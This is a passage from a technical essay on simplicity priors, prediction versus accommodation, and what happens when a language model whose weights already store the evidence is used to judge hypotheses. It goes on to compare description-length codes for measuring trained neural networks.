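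Suppose a quantity equals the time (1 at time 1, 2 at time 2 and so on), but each measurement has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. The measurements at times 1 to 5 are 1.4, 1.2, 3.9, 3.5 and 5.0. Then log L is minus half the sum of the squared differences between the measurements and the model's values, plus a constant that is the same for every model and can be left out.

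| Model | k | log L | Score | Prediction for time 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line | 1 | −5.4 | −6.4 | 3.0 |
| Straight line | 2 | −0.9 | −2.9 | 5.9 |
| Parabola | 3 | −0.9 | −3.9 | 6.0 |
| Fourth-degree curve | 5 | 0 | −5.0 | 24.4 |

The fourth-degree curve passes through every point and then predicts 24.4 for time 6, when the true value is 6. AIC chooses the straight line without a sixth measurement. (The parabola predicts just as well here because its extra term is almost zero.)

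AIC works like this only if the modeller counts the parameters honestly. Douglas and Magnus point out that anyone can fix the coefficients of a high-order polynomial until only one remains free. Doing this to the fourth-degree curve raises its score from −5 to −1, ahead of the straight line. Forster and Sober call this the subfamily problem and argue that their wider framework rules out such tricks. Douglas and Magnus reply that fixed values are sometimes justified and that no formal rule determines when. They conclude that successful predictions are still needed to check that someone has applied AIC properly. Description length handles this trick better, since a coefficient takes up bits whether it is fixed or free.

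### What the penalty depends on

Norton argues that AIC does not show that simplicity itself is a guide to truth. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, he explains that its derivation assumes that the true system belongs to the model under test and that the sample is large, but not that nature is simple. Akaike looked for the estimates that perform best on average over all the data sets the system might produce. Extra parameters inflate the fit to any single data set, and subtracting k, the number of parameters, corrects for this. Norton therefore regards simplicity as a stand-in for facts about the background situation.

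Norton gives the example of a bus that arrives at 11:58, 12:04 and 12:02 on successive days. A repeating cycle of those three times fits the data perfectly, but most people would conclude that the bus comes at roughly 12:00. Norton thinks this judgement should rest on what we know about buses. If the bus company had a timetable that rotated every three days, the cycle would be the better hypothesis, even though it would be no simpler.

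Norton also thinks Forster and Sober were too quick to extend their conclusions to cases that do not essentially depend on noise, such as the choice between Copernican and Ptolemaic astronomy. The running example has no noise either. The reversed rule has at most one parameter that the right rule lacks, the position of the break. AIC would penalize that parameter by 1 unit, or about 1.4 bits, whereas the reversal adds 22 bits to the description. Averaging over repeated data sets does not help if each covers the same 1,000 items, because a break after item 1,000 never appears in any of them.

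If the next 1,000 outcomes follow the rule, they rule out all of these reversals that would have begun among them. But the combined odds of all later reversals would fall only from 1 in 460 to about 1 in 510. This effect comes from having more data, and it would be the same if nobody had predicted those outcomes.

### Why counting parameters fails for large networks

Douglas and Magnus credit the philosopher Paul Churchland with a neural-network version of the argument about overfitting. His example is a network that learns to tell rocks from mines by sonar. If the network has too much internal structure, its weights can encode each training example separately, and it will do badly on new ones. A network with less structure has to find a general pattern.

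The number of weights is nonetheless a poor measure of how much a network has encoded. A perfect fit to 1,000 yes/no outcomes improves log L over coin-tossing by 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. A network with a million weights has a penalty of 1,000,000, so AIC would rank it below coin-tossing even if it computed the 60-bit rule exactly. The derivation of AIC also assumes a large sample, but here there are a thousand times more weights than outcomes. AIC can err just as badly in the other direction, since the penalty would be only 1 for a single weight whose digits encode the entire record.

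*What is overfitting?* (2021) distinguishes two definitions that researchers often confuse: a model overfits if its test error is very different from its training error, or if a simpler model generalises better. The abstract quotes the machine-learning researcher Mikhail Belkin as observing that an exact fit to noisy training data does not necessarily lead to poor generalisation. This is puzzling only if one expects simpler models to generalise better. Belkin's observation also means that neither a perfect fit nor a huge number of weights is enough to show that a network has a gerrymandered fit.

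### An advantage of accommodation

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that accommodated data are more likely to be accurate than predicted data, other things being equal, and that predictivists overlook this benefit. A scientist who has already published a prediction has a motive to make the data agree with it, whether by fraud or by self-deception. That motive is absent when the scientist does not yet have a hypothesis and can choose one that fits whatever the data turn out to be.

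His proof uses Jeffrey conditionalization, a form of Bayesian updating for uncertain evidence:

new P(H) = P(H|D) × new P(D) + P(H|not D) × new P(not D)

The proof requires that predicted and accommodated data support the hypothesis, H, equally if they are accurate, that the data favour H, and that the evaluator is more confident in the accommodated data. Suppose H has a probability of 80% if the data are accurate and 20% if they are not. An evaluator who is 98% sure that accommodated data are accurate should give H a probability of 78.8%. If the same data had been predicted and the evaluator were only 90% sure of them, the probability would be 74%.

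Dellsén accepts that prediction may have other advantages, which could be larger or smaller in a given case. His argument is also about whether the data can be trusted, not how good the hypothesis is. If everyone trusts the record of 1,000 outcomes, the argument gives no reason to prefer a patched rule.

### What scientists think

Historians have disagreed about whether scientists give predictions more weight, often interpreting the same episodes differently. Schindler surveyed 492 scientists (214 natural and 278 social) and 86 philosophers of science. He recruited them through email lists, social media and heads of department, and all had a relevant PhD or were studying for one. In one question, he asked which was better evidence for a theory: known phenomena that it explains, new phenomena that it correctly predicts, or neither.

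| Answer | Natural scientists | Social scientists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New phenomena are better evidence | 54.7% | 36.4% | 54.7% |
| Both count the same | 33.6% | 42.5% | 32.6% |
| Known phenomena are better evidence | 11.7% | 21.1% | 12.8% |

Predictivism thus had a slim majority among natural scientists and philosophers. Among all 492 scientists, it had about 44%.

A majority of each group said that ad hoc hypotheses are acceptable under certain circumstances (54% of natural scientists, 63% of social scientists and 62% of philosophers). About a quarter of the scientists said that theorists should never use them. When asked how to recognise an ad hoc hypothesis, about 60% of scientists agreed that it lacks independent empirical support, and between 54% and 59% agreed that it has many free parameters. The second answer is close to Forster and Sober's view.

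The survey measures opinions about evidence, and those opinions could be mistaken. Its main question also leaves open whether the theorist used the known phenomena to build the theory. Schindler deliberately omitted this detail because people judging a theory often cannot tell. Someone who prefers new phenomena may therefore be guarding against hidden patching, and might not care about novelty if they could see any patching.

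### What the evaluator has to know

Searching through many comparisons can produce a misleading fit, just as overfitting can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. With so many comparisons, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. An investigator could then present one of them as a hypothesis, and its wording would not show that it came from a search.

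Suppose there are 1,000 possible correlations, and each has a 1-in-20 chance of passing a statistical test when no real relationship exists. About 50 will pass by luck. In a code that treats all 1,000 alike, naming one takes about 10 bits, while passing the test supports it by at most log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits. A simplicity prior based on that code would therefore outweigh the support from passing the test. It would no longer protect against lucky results if the investigator chose the code after seeing them, and an evaluator who saw only the final description would not know that this had happened.

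Lipton's case for predictivism rests on a similar worry, which he calls fudging. Scientists who know the answer they need may force a theory to fit it and sincerely believe the result is natural. Their peers could in principle notice that the fit is forced. When they can't, they can still treat it as a warning that the theory was built to fit evidence already known.

For simplicity to replace new predictions, the evaluator must therefore know which alternatives the author considered, how the author penalised complexity, and whether the code was fixed before anyone saw the data. Dellsén makes the related point about weak predictivism that a prediction can raise an evaluator's confidence only if the evaluator knows it was a prediction. An evaluator who knows neither the selection method nor the full hypothesis cannot check the hypothesis's simplicity, but can still test it on data that its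 author could not have used.

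## What changes when the known facts are stored in the weights

In the earlier calculations, the code used to measure the hypotheses contained nothing about the record of 1,000 outcomes. In practice, people often ask a language model which of several explanations is more plausible, and the model's training text usually includes the facts to be explained. A well-known theorem limits how much the choice of code can matter, which might suggest that this makes little difference.

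### The invariance theorem

For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that for every string x

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The proof works because a universal machine can simulate any other machine, given a description of it. Suppose V needs a 500-bit simulator to run programs written for U. Putting those 500 bits in front of any program for U makes a program for V with the same output, so K_V(x) is at most K_U(x) + 500 for every x. Simulating V on U gives a second constant in the same way, and c is the larger of the two.

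Since c doesn't depend on x, it matters less as x gets longer. Hutter expects c to have a "reasonable size" for natural machines. He considers a length of 100 reasonable and 2^500 unreasonable, and says that "maybe even" 2^30 is reasonable. But 2^30 bits can hold 67 million 16-bit weights, so a constant that Hutter might accept could contain a whole trained network.

Known facts can easily be built into a universal machine. Let U be any universal machine, and let V be a machine that prints a list of 1,000 birthdays, which are arbitrary facts, if its program is the single digit 1. If the program starts with 0, V runs the rest of it as U would. V is therefore also universal, and every program for U runs on V with one extra bit. The list takes about 8,500 bits on U but 1 bit on V. U needs its own copy of the list to imitate V, so the constant is about 8,500 bits.

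In general, the constant has to cover the shortest description of everything that one machine stores and the other lacks. For a network trained on a large body of text, that description may be far longer than the difference in length between any two hypotheses about a known fact. The theorem is then consistent with any ranking of those hypotheses by length.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that how far a sequence's complexity can differ between two machines depends on whether the machines are chosen before or after the sequence is known. If someone chooses the machines first, the two complexities per item converge as the sequence grows. If someone chooses them afterwards, the difference between the complexities "can be literally anything". Training sets a network's weights after the data are in, so a trained network is a machine chosen afterwards.

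Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, draws the corresponding conclusion about hypotheses. For any finite record and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, we can choose a universal language that gives those hypotheses any relative lengths we like. Muhlstein calls some of the essay's results "rather informal", but this one is easy to check, because a language can assign its shortest codewords to any finite set of hypotheses in any order.

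### The network as hypothesis and the network as judge

A network can enter the comparison in two roles, and stored facts are a problem in only one of them.

When the network is the hypothesis, someone proposes the network itself as an account of the data. Hutter gives a bound that applies to any computable probability distribution P:

K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P), up to a constant

The right side is a two-part code: the network's loss on the data x plus the bits that describe the network. If the network has memorised the 1,000 birthdays, its loss on them is zero. The birthdays still have a complexity of about 8,500 bits, so K(P) must be at least that large. Memorising them moves 8,500 bits from the loss to the weights without reducing the total. Because the reference machine is outside the network, the bits needed to store facts in the weights still count, although researchers disagree about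 how to estimate them.

Someone can also write hypotheses down separately and use the network to measure their length. A language model with weights w assigns any text h a probability P_w(h), which gives a hypothesis written as h a length of −log₂ P_w(h) bits. Asking the model which explanation seems more plausible is a looser version of this method. The network serves as the reference machine, so a hypothesis's length doesn't include the bits needed to encode the facts in the network's weights.

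### Reciting the record

Suppose training has stored the 1,000 outcomes in a network's weights, but not the 60-bit rule behind them. One hypothesis is now "recite the stored outcomes, then guess". If it takes 10 bits to retrieve the outcomes and 5 bits to specify that every later answer is a coin toss, this hypothesis takes 15 bits, while the rule still takes 60. The 10 and 5 are invented figures, but an instruction that points to something already in the weights should be short.

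The recitation is therefore 45 bits shorter than the rule, which puts the odds at about 35 trillion to 1 in its favour. Under the original code, the lookup table took 1,000 bits, and the odds were about 10^283 to 1 in favour of the rule. The original table also needed another bit for every new item. A longer record no longer helps the rule, because a network that had stored a million outcomes could still retrieve them in about 10 bits.

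This partly brings back the problem of old evidence. The judge's probability for the record, averaged over all the hypotheses, is about 2^-15 instead of 2^-60, so conditioning on the record multiplies the probability of each fitting hypothesis by only 2^15. The rule's probability rises from 2^-60 to 2^-45, whereas under the original code it rose to nearly 1. If the judge treated the record as certain, the factor would be 1, as in Glymour's argument.

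New outcomes can reverse the order again. The recitation gives each new outcome a probability of one half, so it loses one bit per outcome, while the rule loses none. After 45 new outcomes the two hypotheses are equally probable, and after 55 the rule leads by about 1,000 to 1.

A predictor that gives the rule a weight of 2^-60 still loses at most 60 bits in total if the rule is true. Sterkenburg proves a limit of this kind for every predictor that averages over hypotheses. Under the original code, the predictor loses nearly all 60 bits on the known record and then predicts well. The judge loses only about 15 bits on the known record, so it can lose about 45 more on new items. It predicts little better than a coin toss until it has lost most of those 45 bits.

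Storing the record also shortens the descriptions of other rivals. The 40-bit wrong rule needed 138 bits to list its 20 exceptions. Now it needs only 10 bits to specify that known items come from the stored record and the wrong rule applies to everything else. The reversed rule needed about 17 bits for the position of the reversal. If "after the last stored item" takes only 3 bits, the reversal's total penalty drops from 22 bits to 8, and its odds relative to the right rule rise from about 1 in 3 million to 1 in 256.

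| Hypothesis | Bits in the original code | Bits if the weights hold the record | Bits if the weights hold the record and the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right rule | 60 | 60 | 12 |
| Right rule, reversed after the last known item | 82 | 68 | 20 |
| Wrong rule, corrected on known items | 178 | 50 | 50 |
| Recite the record, then guess | about 1,000 | 15 | 15 |

The corrected wrong rule is only 10 bits ahead of the right rule in the third column, but it takes longer to overcome than the recitation does. It is right on 98% of new items, and if it assigns 98% probability to its answers, it loses an average of 0.14 bits per new outcome, so cancelling its lead takes about 70 outcomes. (If its answers were given with certainty instead, the first wrong one would refute it, after about 50 items on average.) The number of new items needed depends on the size of the lead and on how often the rival rule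 makes a noticeably worse prediction, so a rival that nearly agrees with the right rule can keep a small lead for a long time.

### When the weights also hold the rule

Training may also store the rule itself in the weights. Suppose calling it up then takes 12 bits, as in the last column of the table. That is 3 bits fewer than the recitation takes, so the simplicity prior favors the rule by 8 to 1. If calling up the rule took 18 bits instead, the prior would favor the recitation by 8 to 1. Such small differences could come from the wording of the two instructions, or from how often similar phrases appeared in the training text.

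The known outcomes don't affect this comparison. Both hypotheses fit all of them, and neither gets longer as the record grows, so the lengths would still be 12 and 15 bits with a million known items. But three new outcomes are enough to cancel a 3-bit lead, and the first one refutes a reversal that begins right after the last known item.

The weights do not need to contain the rule explicitly if a program can recover it from the record. The instruction could be "search the 60-bit programs for one that prints the stored outcomes". By the bound used earlier for positions, stating the number 60 takes about 11 bits. If the instruction to search takes 10 more, specifying the rule takes 21 bits, compared with 15 for the recitation, and six new outcomes would cancel that difference.

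But the search may have to cover 2^60 programs, or about 10^18, far more than a network can try while it scores a hypothesis. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the rule has low complexity once the record is available. The comparison of 60 bits with 15 applies to a judge that can reproduce the record but can't carry out the search.

Conditional complexity makes this precise. K(h|w) is the length of the shortest program that outputs h when the machine also receives w at no charge. Conditional and ordinary complexity are connected by the chain rule, which holds up to a small logarithmic term:

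K(w) + K(h|w) = K(h) + K(w|h)

Both sides give the length of a description of w and h together. The left side describes the weights first and the right side describes the hypothesis first. Rearranging gives

K(h|w) = K(h) − [K(w) − K(w|h)]

The expression in brackets is the amount of information the weights contain about the hypothesis. The complexity penalty for each hypothesis therefore falls by that amount. For a list of memorised birthdays, it falls by almost the full 8,500 bits.

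This removes the protection that Hutter saw in the universal prior against hypotheses fitted to the evidence E. With the weights supplied free, his inequality between K(H) and K(E) becomes

K(H|w) ≥ K(E|w), up to a constant

If the weights contain E, the right side of the inequality is only a few bits, so the inequality no longer rules out a short fitted hypothesis.

Hutter recommends conditional complexity as a way to use background knowledge. He puts the knowledge y on an extra input tape and gives each hypothesis a prior of 2^-K(H|y). Because y can't make the true hypothesis longer, he concludes that "extra knowledge never misguides". That is correct for his bound on total error, which depends only on the length of the true hypothesis. But y can shorten the rivals by much more than it shortens the truth. If y already includes the record, presenting the record again as data removes none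 of the rivals that it shortened.

### Using the training evidence twice

Muhlstein describes science and machine learning as a chain of learners, each of which starts with the beliefs that the previous one ended with. This amounts to one long Bayesian inference if each observation enters once. If the same evidence E enters twice, the probability of a hypothesis becomes proportional to

P(E|H)² × P(H)

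Counting E twice does no harm when every hypothesis gives E a probability of 1 or 0, because squaring those values doesn't change them. Double counting matters when the data contain errors.

Suppose the 60-bit rule is true, but the record gives the wrong outcome for 2% of the items. A hypothesis that allows for a 2% error rate loses 5.6 bits on each wrong entry. Adding a clause that reproduces one of these errors avoids that loss but makes the hypothesis about 10 bits longer, because the clause has to identify one item in 1,000. A simplicity prior therefore rejects the clause. If the record is counted twice, the clause saves 11.3 bits and the prior accepts it. Counting the evidence twice halves the weight of complexity relative to fit, so the preferred hypothesis starts to include recording errors.

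Known facts can also be counted twice when a network is used to estimate how probable each hypothesis is. Training has already fitted the network's weights to those facts, which affects its estimates. A user who then gives a hypothesis extra credit for explaining the same facts counts them again.

Existing experiments on how language models respond to evidence test something slightly different. Kim, Kim and Thorne (*From Evidence to Belief*, 2025) asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o questions with and without a supporting passage and had them state their confidence. On the general-knowledge questions in TriviaQA, GPT-3.5-turbo answered 84.6% correctly without a passage, which Kim and colleagues attribute to knowledge in its weights. With the passage, its accuracy rose about 3 percentage points, to 87.9%, but its average confidence rose more than 9 points, from 82.7% to 92.2%.

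This kind of overconfidence could come from counting the same evidence twice or from a general tendency to trust any supporting passage. The comparison cannot separate passages that repeated the training text from passages that added to it. GPT-4o did not show the same pattern on a sample of 200 questions, where its accuracy rose from 94% to 96% and its confidence from 91.5% to 93.3%.

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether models count overlapping reports in a prompt correctly. In each of 2,976 cases, two sources gave three reports each about a hidden yes/no fact, and each report had a 65% chance of being right. Three agreeing reports from one source should have counted as one if they were exact copies and as three if they were independent. The prompt stated how the reports were related, so each case had an exact correct probability.

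Telling Claude Haiku 5.5 to count each source only once reduced its average squared error by 0.030 when the reports were copies and increased it by about the same amount when they were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 independent cases, and their errors rose by 0.044.

These results concern evidence in the prompt, so they do not measure whether a model counts evidence twice when it has already been trained on it. They do suggest that simply telling a model to discount known facts would not reliably fix the problem. The right discount depends on how much the new evidence overlaps with the old, and someone using a trained model usually doesn't know how much its weights already reflect a given fact. A more direct experiment would train one model with the record and another without it, then show the record to both and compare how their judgments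 change.

### Three repairs

One repair is to count the description length of the weights, so that a hypothesis stated with the network's help has length K(w) + K(h|w). If every hypothesis is stated this way, the repair adds the same K(w) to each and leaves their order unchanged. It only has an effect if hypotheses can also be stated without the network. The right rule then takes 60 bits on the original machine, while the recitation takes K(w) + 15 bits.

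Counting the weights toward a hypothesis's description length penalizes the recitation, but it also makes the network almost useless for comparing hypotheses. If a million 16-bit weights add anything close to 16 million bits, nearly every hypothesis has a shorter description without them. The comparison then goes back to the original code and loses whatever useful knowledge the network had. It would be better to count only the stored facts each hypothesis uses, which would add 1,000 bits to the recitation and none to the rule. But that requires tracing those facts through weights that don't store each one in a separate place.

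Another repair is to use a prior that was set without the data. The judge could be a saved copy of the network from before it was trained on the record, or a network trained on the same text with the record removed. The lookup table would then take about 1,000 bits to encode again. This also makes the counterfactual reply to the old-evidence problem practical. That reply depends on what P(E) would have been for someone who did not know E, and a network trained without E gives one estimate.

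This repair requires a suitable earlier copy or a new training run for each body of evidence. It also requires removing every paraphrase of the evidence and everything people concluded from it. To judge general relativity without Mercury's orbit, one would have to remove the astronomical measurements and a century of physics texts that mention the theory's success. The remaining text might be a poor basis for judging any theory of gravity. Even then, some traces of the evidence could remain in the network's design. Muhlstein points out that researchers' experience influences the architecture, the starting weights, the training procedure and the decision about when to stop training.

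The remaining fix is to score hypotheses only on data the network has not seen. This avoids having to measure the complexity of the weights or retrain anything, but it requires enough new data. In the example, the right rule needs 45 new outcomes to catch up with the recitation and about 70 to catch up with the corrected wrong rule.

Some questions, such as what caused a particular historical event, don't offer any new data. For others, researchers can hold back part of the existing data, but this leaves the network with less to learn from. Once someone has used the held-out items to choose between hypotheses, those items are also known evidence for the next hypothesis. This repair therefore brings back the demand for new predictions, which the simplicity prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

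### Whether any language is neutral

The repairs seem to assume that the original code was neutral, but several authors deny that any code is neutral. Sterkenburg notes that a description is short only relative to a code, just as an outcome is probable only relative to a probability distribution. Solomonoff's predictor eventually succeeds on every computable sequence because it gives every computable process some weight, and Sterkenburg doubts that a preference for short descriptions adds anything to this explanation. His earlier paper, *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), concludes that Solomonoff's theory cannot justify Occam's razor, because what it treats as simplicity is a specific assumption about the data.

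Muhlstein argues from symmetry that no language is simpler than the others. Whichever language one starts with, the others look more complicated because they need a simulator, so the ranking depends on the starting language. Muhlstein also compares two models with the same number of adjustable parameters, the line y = Ax + b and the parabola y = x² + Ax + b. They are equally complex by standard measures, and which one predicts better depends on the data.

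A common defence of simplicity priors is that the choice of language stops mattering in the long run, because predictors based on different universal machines converge as data accumulate. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that this conflicts with another standard defence, that computable approximations can replace Solomonoff's uncomputable predictor. Different approximations need not converge with each other. A trained network is computable, so the convergence guarantee doesn't cover it. Calling the network an approximation to Solomonoff's predictor doesn't help either, since Sterkenburg shows that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine.

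These arguments show that a language fixed in advance can be a bad one, for example by having a short word for grue, but they do not show that a language fitted to the data is just as good. A short description is evidence of a regularity only if the language could have failed to provide one. Suppose the 1,000 outcomes had been coin tosses. By the counting argument, a code fixed beforehand has a chance below 2^-985 of describing them in 15 bits. If it did, almost anyone would conclude that the tosses were not random. A network trained on the same tosses may well be able to recall them from a 15-bit instruction whether or not they have a pattern, so the instruction's length is not evidence either way.

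"Fixed in advance" can only mean fixed before the data in question, since every language reflects some earlier experience. According to Muhlstein, this experience makes a notion of simplicity useful, because a long history of learning tends to favour concepts that suit the world. Hutter similarly proposes treating the data as a continuation of all existing scientific knowledge. This gives the predictor a much longer sequence, whereas with short sequences the choice of machine can make the predictions arbitrary. A language model's training text could serve as that existing knowledge, as long as it does not already contain the facts in dispute.

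## Measuring the description length of a trained network

When a network is the hypothesis, its description length includes the facts stored in its weights. That length is hard to measure because writing out every weight overstates it and no program can find the shortest description. Researchers therefore look for a code, fixed in advance, that can describe both the network and the data encoded using it in fewer bits than the data alone. If any code does this, the network is a compressed model. If no known code does, the network may be merely fitted, or the known codes may be too inefficient to show that it compresses the data.

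*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) measures description length as the length of a message. A sender and a receiver both have a set of images, but only the sender has the labels and must transmit them. The sender may use a network to shorten the message, as long as the message includes whatever the receiver needs to reconstruct that network. Without a network, a label with ten possible values takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The full set of labels then takes 199,000 bits for MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and 166,000 bits for CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 small photographs.

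### Sending the weights

The most direct method is a two-part code. The sender transmits the weights w and then the labels y, coded with the probabilities that the network gives them for the inputs x:

length = L(w) − Σ log₂ p_w(y_i | x_i)

At 32 bits per weight, a network with a million weights takes 32 million bits, about 200 times as many as the plain CIFAR10 labels. The sender can reduce this by rounding the weights to fewer bits (quantisation) and deleting those that matter least (pruning). The pruned and quantised CIFAR10 network that Blier and Ollivier cite still takes more than 14 million bits.

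A more drastic method trains the network only within a small random slice of the possible weight settings. The receiver can recreate the slice from a shared random seed, so the sender transmits only the network's position within it. For one MNIST network, this took 290 numbers of 32 bits each, or 9,280 bits, but the network classified only 90% of new digits correctly.

The weakness of these codes is that their length depends mostly on the size of the network. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Requential Coding* that a network with billions of weights must be highly compressible if it has trained on only a few examples. But pruning and quantisation can't find that short description, because the weights usually aren't mostly zero and can't be rounded very far without changing the output.

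### The variational code

The variational code saves bits by sending the weights imprecisely. The sender and receiver agree on a prior α over the weights. Training then produces a distribution β instead of a single setting, usually with a mean and a spread for each weight. The length is

length = KL(β‖α) + average over β of [−Σ log₂ p_w(y_i | x_i)]

KL(β‖α), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log₂(β/α) over weights drawn from β. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as β becomes more specific. If both are normal distributions centred on zero, a weight takes 0 bits when β has the same spread as the prior α, and about 6 bits when β has a hundredth of that spread.

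This is a real code because of the "bits-back" argument. The sender uses random bits to draw a setting of the weights from β. Once the receiver has the weights and the labels, it can work out which random bits the sender used. Those bits can carry another message, so the sender subtracts them from the total.

Blier and Ollivier tested the code on MNIST with true labels and with random ones. With true labels, the message was shorter than the plain labels, and about half of it described the weights. With random labels, the message ended up as long as the plain labels, and the weights held no information. The code correctly shows that fitting random labels saves nothing, even though ordinary training can make the same architecture fit them. But the code describes a network trained to keep its weights imprecise, which is not the network that memorised the labels.

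The code also performed poorly on true labels. It favoured small networks, and the best network for CIFAR10 correctly classified fewer than 70% of new photographs. Blier and Ollivier could not explain this, but they doubted that the prior was the cause, since several priors gave similar results. Shaw and colleagues note that the code still requires a "seemingly arbitrary" choice of prior.

### The prequential code

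The prequential code never sends the weights at all. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender transmits the first few labels without any help from the network, and both sides train on them. The sender uses the trained network to encode the next batch, both sides train again, and so on. If w_k stands for the weights after training on the first k items, the length is

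length = Σ −log₂ p(y_(k+1) | x_(k+1), w_k)

By the end, the receiver has the labels and an exact copy of the trained network. Both sides must use the same random numbers in training, or their copies will differ.

Suppose a network needs 100 of the 1,000 outcomes in the running example to learn the 60-bit rule. Encoding those 100 takes about 100 bits, and encoding the other 900 takes almost none. With a network that only memorises, every outcome takes one bit, because storing the first 999 does not help it predict the last. Both networks end with a training loss of zero, but their prequential lengths are about 100 and 1,000 bits.

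The table gives Blier and Ollivier's results in thousands of bits, with accuracy on new images in brackets. The paper gives two sets of figures for the variational code, so some entries are ranges.

| Code | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain labels, no network | 199 | 166 |
| 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 (98.4%) | over 428,000 (92.9%) |
| Pruned and quantised weights | over 400 (98.4%) | over 14,000 (93.3%) |
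| Random slice | over 9.3 (90%) | over 92.8 (70%) |
| Variational | 22–24 (95.5–98.2%) | 89 (62–67%) |
| Prequential | 4.1 (99.5%) | 45.3 (93.3%) |

The networks differ from row to row, and the three rows marked "over" leave out the bits for the labels. Even so, two CIFAR10 networks with the same accuracy have description lengths that differ by a factor of more than 300. Someone who knew only the pruned and quantised figure would have concluded that a network this accurate was far from compressing its data.

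The prequential code is also inefficient, because a large network can predict very badly when it has seen only a few examples. After 1,000 photographs, one CIFAR10 network was encoding new labels in fewer bits than the plain code, but it needed 5,000 to make up for the extra bits it had used early on. Switching between networks as the data accumulate reduces the number of extra bits.

### Separating the model from the data

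The prequential length covers the data and the network together, and every bit of it goes toward a label. To estimate the network's share, researchers subtract what the labels would take with the final network. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, call the result the prequential regret:

regret = prequential length − final network's loss on the training labels

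Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, the regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, measured with a code based on how the weights vary with the training labels. The proof assumes that the network gives its training labels at least as much probability as someone could give them by inferring them from the weights. They say this assumption can fail when a network memorises so strongly that its weights almost identify the labels, and that nobody can check it directly for a realistic network. The guarantee is therefore least secure for the networks most likely to have merely fitted their training data.

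In experiments on 540 networks trained on CIFAR10, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training and test error, while an earlier estimate of the information in the weights correlated at only 0.08. But some of the regret's advantage comes from how it is computed. The prequential code scores each batch before the network trains on it, so the regret already compares performance on unseen items with performance on the training set.

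Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the loss on new items instead:

excess description length = prequential length − n × average loss on new items

If a network memorises 1,000 coin tosses, its prequential length is about 1,000 bits and its final training loss is zero, so its regret is about 1,000 bits. Each new toss still takes one bit to encode, so its excess description length is about zero. Regret measures how much the network stored, and excess description length measures how much of that helps it predict new items. For a network that learned the 60-bit rule from 100 outcomes, both are about 100 bits. The two measures differ by n times the gap between test loss and training loss, so telling the two networks apart this way still requires new data.

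Finzi and colleagues also point out that subtraction does not produce an actual code for the network. Each of the two lengths can be longer than the shortest possible description, so their difference could be too small or too large.

Qiu and colleagues avoid the subtraction with a method they call requential coding. It trains a second network, the student, on examples that the student generates itself. A teacher network, usually one learning from the real data, chooses which of these examples to use. The sender and receiver can both generate the same candidates from a shared random seed, so the message only has to say which candidate the teacher chose. The cost at each step is roughly KL(teacher‖student), which is small when the two networks nearly agree. The total is therefore

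length ≈ Σ KL(teacher‖student), summed over training steps

This length does not depend directly on the number of weights or the randomness of the data. For language models whose size and training data make the best use of a fixed computing budget, it is about one bit per weight. Qiu and colleagues also find that, among models with the same loss, larger ones have shorter descriptions. The code describes the student exactly, but the student only approximates the teacher and may lack some of the facts the teacher stored. A short code for the student therefore does not prove that the teacher stored little.

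### One network and many data sets

A compression rate that leaves out the weights can be very misleading. *Language Modeling Is Compression* uses a model with 70 billion parameters to compress 1 GB of text. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 140 GB. Even if the model shrinks the text to a tenth of its size, the message with the weights included is about 140 times as long as the original text.

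One reply is that the receiver needs only one copy of the network, however many texts follow. At a saving of 0.9 GB per text, the total saving matches the size of the weights after about 156 texts of that size. If one bit per weight were enough for a model this large, the weights would take about 9 GB, and the saving would match that after ten texts.

This is a fair reply for the network as a whole, since a model far too large to compress one text can still compress a large collection. But spreading the model's description length over the whole collection also makes individual patches harder to detect. A network that saves many gigabytes on ordinary text could store the 1,000 outcomes one by one, and the extra 1,000 bits would hardly change the total. A good overall compression rate therefore doesn't rule out a gerrymandered fit to a particular set of facts.

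### From description length to error on new items

A short description also limits how badly a model can do on new items. The simplest version assumes that the n training items are independent draws from one source. For a hypothesis chosen before the draw, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by more than ε:

chance ≤ e^(−2nε²)

Training chooses the network after the draw, so the limit has to hold for all hypotheses at once. Let δ be the total chance of failure we are willing to accept, and give each hypothesis of K bits a share of δ × 2^-K. These shares add up to at most δ, because no codeword begins another. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ × 2^-K and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

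true error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

With 10 million yes/no labels and δ = 5%, the last term is about 0.19 for a model of 1 million bits, so a model of that length with no training errors is wrong on at most 19% of new items. A lookup table takes 10 million bits, which raises the limit to 59%, above the 50% error rate of random guessing. More data would not help the table, because K grows with n and the limit stays near 59%. For a model of fixed length, the limit shrinks toward the training error as n grows.

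Here too, the code has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. Giving a network a one-bit codeword after training would produce a limit of 0.04%, even for a lookup table, but the proof would fail because the shares of δ would depend on the data drawn.

Like Hutter's guarantee for independent draws, the bound does not protect against a late reversal. With 1,000 outcomes, the limit would be about 15% for the right rule and 17% for the reversed rule, but both limits apply only to cases where the two rules give the same answers.

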